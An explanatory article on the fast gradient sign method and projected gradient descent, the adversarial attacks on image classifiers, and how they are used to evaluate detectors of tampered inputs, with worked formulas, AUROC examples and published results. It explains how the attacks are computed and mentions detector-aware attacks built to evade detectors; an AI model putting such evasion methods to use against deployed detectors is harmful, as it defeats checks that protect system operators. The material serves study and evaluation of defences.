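# The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent as tests for detectors of anomalous inputs

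## Adversarial inputs, perturbation budgets and detector scores

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, an attacker alters a picture of a cat too slightly for most people to notice, and the network labels it a truck. The idea is older than modern neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early instances to 1988 and cites work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. It credits Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues with independently finding an effective general method in 2013.

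An input-anomaly detector flags inputs that look tampered with, so that a person or another program can check them before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once by a small fixed amount. A network that reads handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a classifier's own confidence is a poor substitute for a detector. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps under the same limit on the total change. Researchers commonly test detectors on images altered by one or both methods.

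### A classifier, its loss and the input gradient

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so a network that classifies it receives 3,072 numbers. The network returns ten probabilities, one for each class, that add up to one. For a photograph of a cat, it might give "cat" a probability of 0.90.

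The loss is a number that measures how bad this answer is, given the true label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Here that is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If the network had given "cat" only 0.10, the loss would have been 2.30. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the average loss over many labelled pictures.

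An attacker leaves the model's parameters unchanged and alters the image to raise the loss. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel value rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. The loss therefore rises when the attacker slightly increases a value whose gradient entry is positive or decreases one whose entry is negative. Backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, produces the whole gradient with little computation.

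If the gradient's entries have an average size of 0.04, an invented but reasonable figure, then moving one value by a single brightness level (1/255 of the full range) typically changes the loss by less than 0.0002. Moving all 3,072 values by one level, each in the direction given by the sign of its entry, raises the loss by about 0.48. Moving them by eight levels raises it by nearly 3.9, which is enough to ruin the classification. These totals are only estimates because the gradient changes as the image changes, and FGSM and PGD differ in how they deal with that.

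Goodfellow and his co-authors used the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. If a unit multiplies *n* inputs by weights of average size *m* and adds up the results, changing every input by ε, with signs that match the weights, shifts the output by ε*mn*. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each input stays fixed. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its signs don't consistently match the weights, so its contributions cancel on average. In a control experiment, a digit-reading network trained on images with random noise of the same size as the attack still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

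### The size of a change

Attackers work under a budget, since anyone can make a classifier fail by replacing the cat with a truck. The usual budget for FGSM and PGD is the infinity norm, written ε, which is the largest amount by which any single pixel value may change. For an original picture *x* and an altered one *x′*, the rule is

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

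Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, where one brightness level is 1/255, or about 0.004. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by at most eight levels. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values by up to eight levels at once.

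The L2 (Euclidean) norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits their combined size but lets an attacker concentrate them in a few values. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change a single value by half the brightness range, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by just over two brightness levels.

The meaning of a perturbation budget ε depends on the scale of the pixel values. In their best-known demonstration, on the image network GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007. That corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values, but on a 0 to 1 scale it would be nearly two levels. For handwritten digits they used 0.25, about eight times 8/255. They justified this by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

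### From a score to a flag

A detector gives each input *x* an anomaly score *s*(*x*) and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

Suppose five clean pictures score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four attacked pictures score 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The two rates then depend on the threshold.

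| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

A paper could report any of these rows as its main result, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. One remedy is to fix the false positive rate in advance. *Learning to Verify* (2026), for example, sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs and reports the detection rate at that threshold.

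The other common remedy is to do without a threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out the reading that makes the number intelligible: it is the probability that a random positive example, here an attacked input, scores higher than a random negative one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the full formula, in which ties count one half:

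$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_{\text{att}}) > s(x_{\text{clean}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(x_{\text{att}}) = s(x_{\text{clean}})\big).$$

The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one attacked and one clean picture. The attacked picture that scores 0.35 outscores three of the clean ones, the one at 0.5 outscores four, and the other two outscore all five. The attacked picture therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

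Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate accounts for how rare attacks are. If one input in a thousand is an attack, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against plain accuracy when one class is much larger. They add that AUROC is not ideal then either. If a million inputs include a thousand attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 900 attacks and 49,950 clean inputs, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

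Papers also disagree about which attacked inputs to count in the detection rate. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, counts only the altered images that fooled the classifier, while *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) divides by all adversarial samples. The difference can be large for a one-step attack such as FGSM. At a budget of 8/255, the review's CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 14.45% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.78% under PGD. Suppose that 86 out of 100 FGSM images fool the classifier, and that a detector flags 70 of those and 2 of the other 14. Its detection rate is 81% if only the successful attacks count and 72% if all of them do. For PGD the two rates are nearly equal, because almost every image fools the classifier.

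### Two ways to build a detector

Some detectors, which the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues calls supervised, learn from attacked examples. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes an early one. The researchers first trained a classifier in the normal way, then made an adversarial version of every training image. They froze the classifier, attached a small extra network to one of its layers, and trained that network to distinguish the clean images from the adversarial ones. The small network's output is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial.

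Other detectors learn only what normal inputs look like and flag inputs that differ. The review calls them unsupervised and counts feature squeezing among them. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker more ways to alter them. The method removes some of that detail, for instance by storing fewer colour levels or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified image. If the two predictions differ by more than a threshold, it flags the input. Researchers do not use an attack to design the detector, but they still need one to measure its detection rate.

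A weakness of supervised detectors is that the defender has to guess the attack. *NeuroTrace* (2026) notes that these detectors can be sensitive to the attack's settings and may generalise poorly to attacks absent from their training. Unsupervised detectors do not require this guess, but they assume that an attack will disturb whichever property of normal inputs the designer chose to model.

### What the attacker knows

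Standard FGSM and PGD need the classifier's gradient, so the attacker must have access to the classifier or to a good imitation of it. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge the attacker may have about the detector. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and the features it uses, but not its internal design or training data, and so has to build an approximation. An attacker with perfect knowledge has access to everything, including the detector's output.

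An important choice in a test is which quantity the attack tries to raise or lower. A detector-unaware attack optimizes only the classifier's loss. A detector-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, adds the detector's score to the objective to find an image that fools the classifier and also scores as normal. Either kind can use FGSM or PGD steps.

The term "white-box" blurs this distinction. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, and the term includes attacks that account for any added defenses. In the 2021 review's experiments, "white-box" attackers have full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the detectors. A high detection rate in that setting is evidence only about attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

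### Why the score depends on the test attack

The false positive rate depends only on the clean inputs and the threshold, but the detection rate and the AUROC can change with the attack, because each attack produces different inputs. In the example above with five clean pictures, suppose the same detector gives scores of 0.15, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 when a different attack is applied to the same four originals. At a threshold of 0.45, the false positive rate is still 20%, but the detection rate falls from 75% to 50% and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.60.

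The choice of attack can affect which detector score is best, as well as which images are in the test set. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* explains for unusual inputs in general, the best possible score is the likelihood of the input among unusual inputs divided by its likelihood among normal ones. No other score gives a higher detection rate at any false positive rate. This ratio is a different function for FGSM images than for PGD images, so the ideal detector for one attack may not be ideal for the other. A supervised detector in effect estimates the ratio for the attacks in its training set, while an unsupervised detector has data only for the denominator.

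FGSM dates from 2014, the extra-network detector from February 2017 and feature squeezing from April 2017. Later that year, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the case for PGD as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, citing feature squeezing as earlier work. The first detectors therefore faced FGSM and other attacks of the time. According to the 2021 review, feature squeezing was originally tested against FGSM, its multi-step relative the basic iterative method (BIM) and three attacks of other kinds, but not PGD.

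PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, but in recent results it is not always harder to detect. *AEGIS* (2026), a detector for vision sensors, has an AUROC of 96.1% on FGSM and 94.2% on PGD, so it detects PGD slightly less well. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports a much larger gap in the opposite direction. Its detector measures how closely a network's behaviour on a new input is tied to its behaviour on a set of trusted inputs, and on a CIFAR-10 classifier it scored 0.880 on FGSM and 0.982 on PGD. How reliably an attack fools a classifier therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to detect, which depends on what the detector measures.

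## How the two attacks are computed

FGSM and PGD are approximate solutions to one problem. For an image *x* with true label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ inside the budget that raises the loss *L* the most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y).$$

As Andriushchenko and Flammarion note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), finding the exact worst-case perturbation for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. FGSM approximates this perturbation using a single gradient, while PGD computes a new gradient after each small step.

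### One step from a straight-line estimate

Write *g* for the gradient of the loss at the clean image, with one entry *g<sub>i</sub>* for each pixel value. Close to *x*, a straight-line estimate (the first-order Taylor expansion) can stand in for the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Only the sum depends on the attacker's choice. Each of its terms contains the change to a single pixel value, and the infinity-norm budget limits each change separately, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If *g<sub>i</sub>* is positive, the best change is +ε, and if it is negative, the best change is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|*g<sub>i</sub>*|. Putting the terms together gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published:

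$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, this estimate is nearly 3.9 at a budget of 8/255. The attacker then clips any value below 0 or above 1 so the result is still a valid image. The attack takes one run of backpropagation.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately. It therefore changes a value whose gradient entry is 0.0001 by as much as a value whose entry is 1. An L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the same argument gives a step along the gradient itself, ε*g*/‖*g*‖₂, which changes values most where the gradient is large.

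### Where one step is exact

The straight-line estimate is exact if the function is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues' sum ε*mn* describes such a case, a single unit that only adds up its weighted inputs. The unit's gradient with respect to the input is its list of weights *w* everywhere, so no other change within the ε limit shifts the output more than FGSM's. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, an average weight magnitude of 0.05 (an invented figure) and an ε of 0.25, the output shifts by 9.8, although the average pixel contributes only 0.0125.

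FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a two-class model that applies a curve to one such weighted sum. With labels *y* = ±1, its loss is

$$L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big),$$

where *b* is a constant that the model learns. This loss is not a straight line, but it always rises as *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) falls. The attacker only has to make that quantity as small as the budget allows, which means changing each input by −ε*y* sign(*w<sub>i</sub>*). The sign of the loss gradient is −*y* sign(*w<sub>i</sub>*), so FGSM makes exactly this change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits with an ε of 0.25. No multi-step attack under the same budget could have raised the loss further.

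This guarantee does not hold for models with more than two classes, even if they have only one layer. Each class has its own weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that one change usually cannot line up with all of them. FGSM weights the classes by their probabilities at the clean image, but the wrong class with the most weight may not be the easiest to reach at the edge of the budget. In practice this can weaken the attack only slightly. Their one-layer classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of FGSM images at the same ε.

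### Many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the FGSM step with a smaller step size α, computing a fresh gradient each time. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the clean image and, after every step, clips each value to stay within the budget ε of its clean value and within the valid pixel range. They changed each value by one brightness level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in levels. A budget of 8 levels therefore gets ten steps, enough for any value to reach the limit of the budget.

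PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random starting point. The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Add to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and +ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. Call this image *x*⁰.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image *xᵗ*.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest value inside the budget. Then clip it to the range from 0 to 1.
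5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In one line,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where Π stands for step 4. Mathematicians call this step a projection, because it replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside. The region here is a box, so projecting means clipping each value separately.

With a budget of 8 levels, the earlier red value of 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If PGD randomly starts it at 125 and uses a step of 2, two steps with a positive gradient take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If changes to the other pixels have made this value's gradient negative, the next step takes it to 126. FGSM would have moved it from 120 straight to 128 or 112 and stopped.

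Projected gradient descent is called "descent" because raising the loss, as the attack does, is the same as descending on its negative. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size α simpler to set. Each step moves every input value by α regardless of the gradient's size, so a tester can set α as a fraction of ε and use that setting on any classifier.

Without a random start, PGD is the same as FGSM if it takes a single step with α equal to ε, and the same as BIM if it takes many steps. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists BIM and PGD as separate attacks with the same main settings, and describes PGD as restarting from many points inside the budget. Other papers use the names more loosely. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), the simplest form of PGD starts at the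 clean image, while Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, starts it at a uniformly random point. Anyone comparing two detectors' scores on "PGD" needs to check which version each team ran.

Some papers add a random start to FGSM as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that this makes the change smaller on average, because one step from a random point, followed by clipping, leaves many values short of the ε limit. With a step of 1.25ε, the root-mean-square change is about 0.89ε, or about 7 levels when the budget is 8. In a plain FGSM image, by contrast, every value moves the full ε unless clipping stops it or its gradient is exactly zero.

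All these attacks also have a targeted form, in which the attacker picks a wrong class and changes the input to lower the loss for that class. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class the network rated least likely, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

### What the random start does

FGSM always produces the same image from a given photograph and classifier, but PGD can produce many, depending on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For each test image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and their changes from the original were nearly perpendicular to each other.

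PGD runs from 100,000 starting points all reached about the same loss, so another gradient method is unlikely to reach a much higher one. This result was the basis for treating PGD as the strongest attack that uses gradients alone, though Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima could exist. It also matters for detectors that two PGD runs on one photograph can be equally damaging and still produce pixel patterns with little in common.

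Projected gradient descent has partial theoretical support. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved that, with high probability, projected gradient steps quickly come close to a local maximum, a point where no small move raises the loss further. They also proved that this point usually lies on the edge of the budget. Their proof assumes a small L2 budget, steps along the raw gradient, and a very wide two-layer network with random, untrained weights, so it does not cover sign steps against a trained image classifier.

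### A loss on which one step gains nothing

An example with two pixel values shows how the attacks come apart. Let *a* and *b* be the changes to the two values, measured in units of ε, so that each must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss is

$$L = 2a + b - 3ab .$$

The gradient of the loss is (2 − 3*b*, 1 − 3*a*), which equals (2, 1) at the clean image, (0, 0). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both values by the full budget and arrives at (1, 1). The straight-line estimate of the loss there is 3, but the true loss is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, the same as at the clean image.

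PGD with a step size of 0.5 and no random start, which is the basic iterative method (BIM), takes its first step in the same direction as FGSM but recomputes the gradient before each later step.

| Point (*a*, *b*) | Loss | Gradient | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1) | raise both |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | raise *a*, lower *b* |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, −2) | *a* is at its limit; lower *b* |
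| (1, −0.5) | 3 | (3.5, −2) | *a* is at its limit; lower *b* |
| (1, −1) | 4 | (5, −2) | both are at their limits; stay |

At (1, 0) the sign step would take *a* to 1.5, and the projection returns it to 1. The attack ends at (1, −1) with a loss of 4, the highest of any allowed point. With either value held fixed, the loss is linear in the other, so the maximum must lie at a corner of the square, and the four corners have losses of 4, 2, 0 and −6.

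FGSM fails here because the term −3*ab* makes the effect of changing *a* depend on *b*, and vice versa. Raising *b* helps only while *a* is below 1/3, but FGSM relies on the gradient at (0, 0), which doesn't show this.

The example also shows a risk of the random start. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.8), the gradient is (−0.4, 2.5), and the next step leads to (−1, 1). The loss there is 2, half the highest available, and the gradient is (−1, 4), so PGD stays at that point. Testers therefore run PGD from several random starts and keep the most damaging result for each image.

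If the budget is reduced to *s* units per value, FGSM reaches (*s*, *s*), where the loss is 3*s* − 3*s*². The loss at the corner (*s*, −*s*) is *s* + 3*s*². When *s* is below 1/3, FGSM's corner has the higher loss and is the exact maximum. Above 1/3, the other corner has the higher loss, and above 1/2, FGSM's loss decreases as the budget grows.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive that turning point for any loss with a constant curvature. Let *p* be the sign of the gradient and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which records how each gradient entry changes as each pixel value changes. Along the FGSM direction, the loss after a step of size α is

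$$L(x+\alpha p) = L(x) + \alpha\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^\top H p ,$$

where ‖*g*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If the curvature term *p*ᵀ*Hp* is negative, the loss peaks at α = ‖*g*‖₁ / (−*p*ᵀ*Hp*). In the example this is 3/6 = 0.5, and any larger FGSM step overshoots.

Kurakin and colleagues observed something similar when they attacked Inception v3, a full-size image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved its accuracy with a budget of 2 brightness levels. Larger budgets made little difference until about 32 levels, and accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, when even people could no longer recognise the pictures. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48 levels. They attribute this to FGSM adding noise in proportion to the budget, while the iterative attacks use the same budget for finer changes.

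### When the two attacks nearly coincide

The increase in loss that FGSM's linear approximation predicts grows in proportion to ε, while the error from curvature grows with ε², so the error hardly matters when ε is small enough. Mądry and colleagues report that at small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find images close to those that PGD finds.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives a measure of what "linear enough" means. It is the largest gap, anywhere in the budget, between the true loss and the straight-line estimate:

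$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g^\top\delta\,\big| .$$

This number, γ, limits how far FGSM's loss can fall below the highest loss in the budget. The loss anywhere in the budget is at most the highest straight-line estimate plus γ, and FGSM's loss is at least that estimate minus γ, so the shortfall is at most 2γ. In the two-value example, γ is 3, so the limit is 6, and the actual shortfall is 4.

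Computing γ takes a search, so researchers often measure how far the gradient turns instead. Andriushchenko and Flammarion take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point in the budget. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They tracked it while training a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM images at 8/255. For about the first 23 passes through the data, the average PGD loss was never more than 1.05 times the average FGSM loss. Then, within a single pass, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The classifier's accuracy on PGD images dropped from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy on FGSM images jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM and PGD changes also stopped pointing in similar directions. The budget was the same throughout, so ε alone isn't enough to tell whether the two attacks produce similar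 images.

Teymourian and colleagues examined a classifier after such a collapse. FGSM often fooled it with a step of 2/255 but seldom with 6/255. The loss rose and fell again along the FGSM direction, as it does along the diagonal of the two-value example. They also show that, for a small step, 1 minus the cosine grows with the square of the step size and depends only on the part of the curvature that turns the gradient. In the example, the first half-unit step turns the gradient from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5), and the cosine between the two is 0.32.

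Training experiments give indirect evidence that FGSM and PGD differ more at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that classifiers trained against one-step and ten-step attacks were about equally robust at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on a set of house-number photographs. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, training with randomly started FGSM gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found a similar pattern in classifiers that start from a pretrained model. At ε = 16, FGSM training led to 6.3% lower accuracy on clean images and 10.0% lower robustness than training with seven-step PGD.

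How much FGSM and PGD images differ depends as much on the classifier as on the budget. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet images and found that robust training lowered a measure of departure from linearity about a hundredfold. The two attacks' images will therefore probably differ more when a detector guards an ordinarily trained classifier than when it guards a robust one.

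A gradient that turns quickly is a sign that FGSM and PGD will give different results, but it is a poor guide to how well the classifier resists either attack. Durgule's small study of clothing pictures compared two networks, one trained against PGD at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. At the start of a 20-step attack at 0.1, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second. Yet at a budget of 0.2, the second network classified 68% of attacked images correctly, compared with 8% for the first.

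At larger budgets, the two attacks can change an image in opposing directions. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes whose inner product with the gradient at the clean image was negative. Under the straight-line estimate, such a change lowers the loss, so FGSM could never produce it.

### The linear explanation and a direct test

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, and the effects of many tiny input changes then add up as they do in a weighted sum. Their main evidence was that FGSM, a one-step attack based on a linear approximation of the loss, fools so many networks.

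Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each patch of its input space, and a new patch begins wherever the input to some ReLU changes sign. Their algorithm follows a straight line between two images and finds every point where a patch ends. They ran it from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified, and counted the patches per unit of distance. If the strict form of the linear explanation were right, both images would lie in the same patch.

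The lines crossed many patches, and more than lines of the same length in random directions did. In one set of results for ordinarily trained networks, the median image had 1.36 times as many patches per unit of distance along the FGSM direction as along a random one. The ratio ran from 0.99 to 1.76 for the middle half of the images, so for roughly a quarter of all images the network was no less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer patches than in ordinary ones, consistent with the later ImageNet result.

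A hundred patches with nearly the same slope would behave like one, so besides counting patches, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in each patch on the way to the FGSM image. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the straight-line estimate describes the network poorly even over this short distance.

That is strong evidence against the explanation as Goodfellow and colleagues stated it, but it is less of a problem for FGSM as an attack. An error of this kind can come from a gradient that changes direction or from one that only grows. If the gradient triples in length without changing direction, the error is 200%, but FGSM's signs are still right. FGSM succeeds if the loss at the end of the step is high enough for the classifier to fail, even if the loss curves considerably along the way.

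## What each attack leaves in the pixels and inside the network

A detector receives only the finished image, so its score depends on where within the budget ε the attack ended. FGSM changes almost every pixel value by the full ε. PGD may change many values by much less than ε and still raise the loss and the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer much more. FGSM should therefore be easier to detect from noise in the pixels, while PGD may be easier to detect from the activations, the values the network computes in its layers for a given input.

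### The size of the change

The L2 norm of a change, unlike ε, depends on how many values the attacker moves. If an image has *d* values and each moves by ε, the L2 norm is ε√*d*. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that is 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74. If the changes are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, their average square is ε²/3 and the L2 norm is ε√(*d*/3), or about 1.00. The first change has three times the squared L2 norm of the second, though both stay within the same ε limit.

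| Colour image | Values | L2 size, every value at ±8/255 | L2 size, values spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3.48 | 2.01 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 6.95 | 4.02 |
| 224 × 224 (usual for ImageNet) | 150,528 | 12.2 | 7.03 |

FGSM with a random start falls between the two columns. A lemma in *Make Some Noise* (2022) gives its expected squared size for a step of α:

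$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

With α = 0, only the random start remains, so the formula gives the result for evenly spread values. With α = 2ε, every value ends at the limit, wherever it started. With the usual step of 1.25ε, the perturbation to a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of 1.54.

The size of a PGD perturbation depends on how the tester runs the attack. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran PGD until it converged on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, with a budget ε of 8/255. Most values in the perturbation ended at +ε or −ε, as they did on ImageNet. According to *Square Attack* (2019), a paper on a gradient-free attack, successful infinity-norm perturbations usually have every value at one of these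 limits. A fully converged PGD perturbation can therefore be about as large as an FGSM perturbation.

PGD changes pixels less when it takes fewer or smaller steps. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes kept PGD from ever reaching the edge of the budget, so the effective budget was well below ε. This happens because steps partly cancel. Ten steps of one brightness level could move a pixel value ten levels if they all went the same way, but they would typically move it only about three (the square root of ten) if the sign of its gradient flipped at random.

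Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features*, measured the L2 size of three attacks at the same ε on ImageNet. Against the classifier ResNet-50, FGSM's changes averaged 11.4, PGD's 8.5 and BIM's 4.5, and two other classifiers gave nearly the same figures. They list ε as 0.3, but that would give FGSM's changes a size of about 116 on a 224 × 224 image. An ε of 0.03 would give 11.6, and clipping at black and white could account for the small shortfall. If 0.03 is right, the root-mean-square change was 0.73ε for PGD and 0.39ε for BIM, compared with 0.58ε for changes spread evenly between −ε and ε.

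*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested attacks on metrics that judge which of two images looks more like a third. Against metrics learned by neural networks, PGD reversed more judgements than FGSM at the same ε, with a smaller change to the image. Raising PGD's step size made it even stronger but also changed more pixels by over 0.01.

### Two ideal detectors

Suppose a detector measures only pixel noise, as the exact average squared size of an image's fine grain, and an attack adds its own average squared change to the reading. Clean images differ in their natural grain, so suppose their readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ε²/3, an invented figure. FGSM then raises the reading by ε², or three standard deviations, and a PGD change spread evenly inside the budget raises it by one. For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are Δ standard deviations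 apart, the AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.98 for FGSM and 0.76 for PGD. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector catches 91% of FGSM images and 26% of PGD images.

FGSM's disadvantage as an attack shrinks as PGD uses more of its budget. If PGD's changes are as large relative to FGSM's as Yin and colleagues measured, the detector's AUROC on PGD rises to 0.88. If PGD changes every value by the maximum allowed, the AUROC is the same for both attacks. The calculation assumes that the attack's changes are unrelated to the picture's own grain and that the detector ignores how they are arranged. It does not depend on whether the image fools the classifier.

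Now imagine a second detector that measures how far the activations in a late layer have moved from those of the clean original. Let *A* be the distance that the activations move per unit of L2 change in the pixels. The displacement is then *A*‖δ‖₂, and PGD's is larger than FGSM's when

$$\frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A_{\text{FGSM}}} > \frac{\|\delta_{\text{FGSM}}\|_2}{\|\delta_{\text{PGD}}\|_2}.$$

If PGD's changes are spread evenly, the right-hand side is √3, or about 1.73, so PGD has to use each unit of pixel change at least 1.73 times as effectively as FGSM. With the sizes from Yin and colleagues, the factor is 1.35.

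Whether PGD does this depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss is nearly linear, both attacks push the image in almost the same direction, so their amplifications are about equal. FGSM is then easier for the second detector to catch if PGD stops short of the limits, and otherwise the two are equally easy. Where the gradient changes direction quickly, FGSM may use the full perturbation allowed and raise the loss only a little, as in the earlier example with two pixel values. PGD is then easier for this detector to catch if late activations move further as the loss rises.

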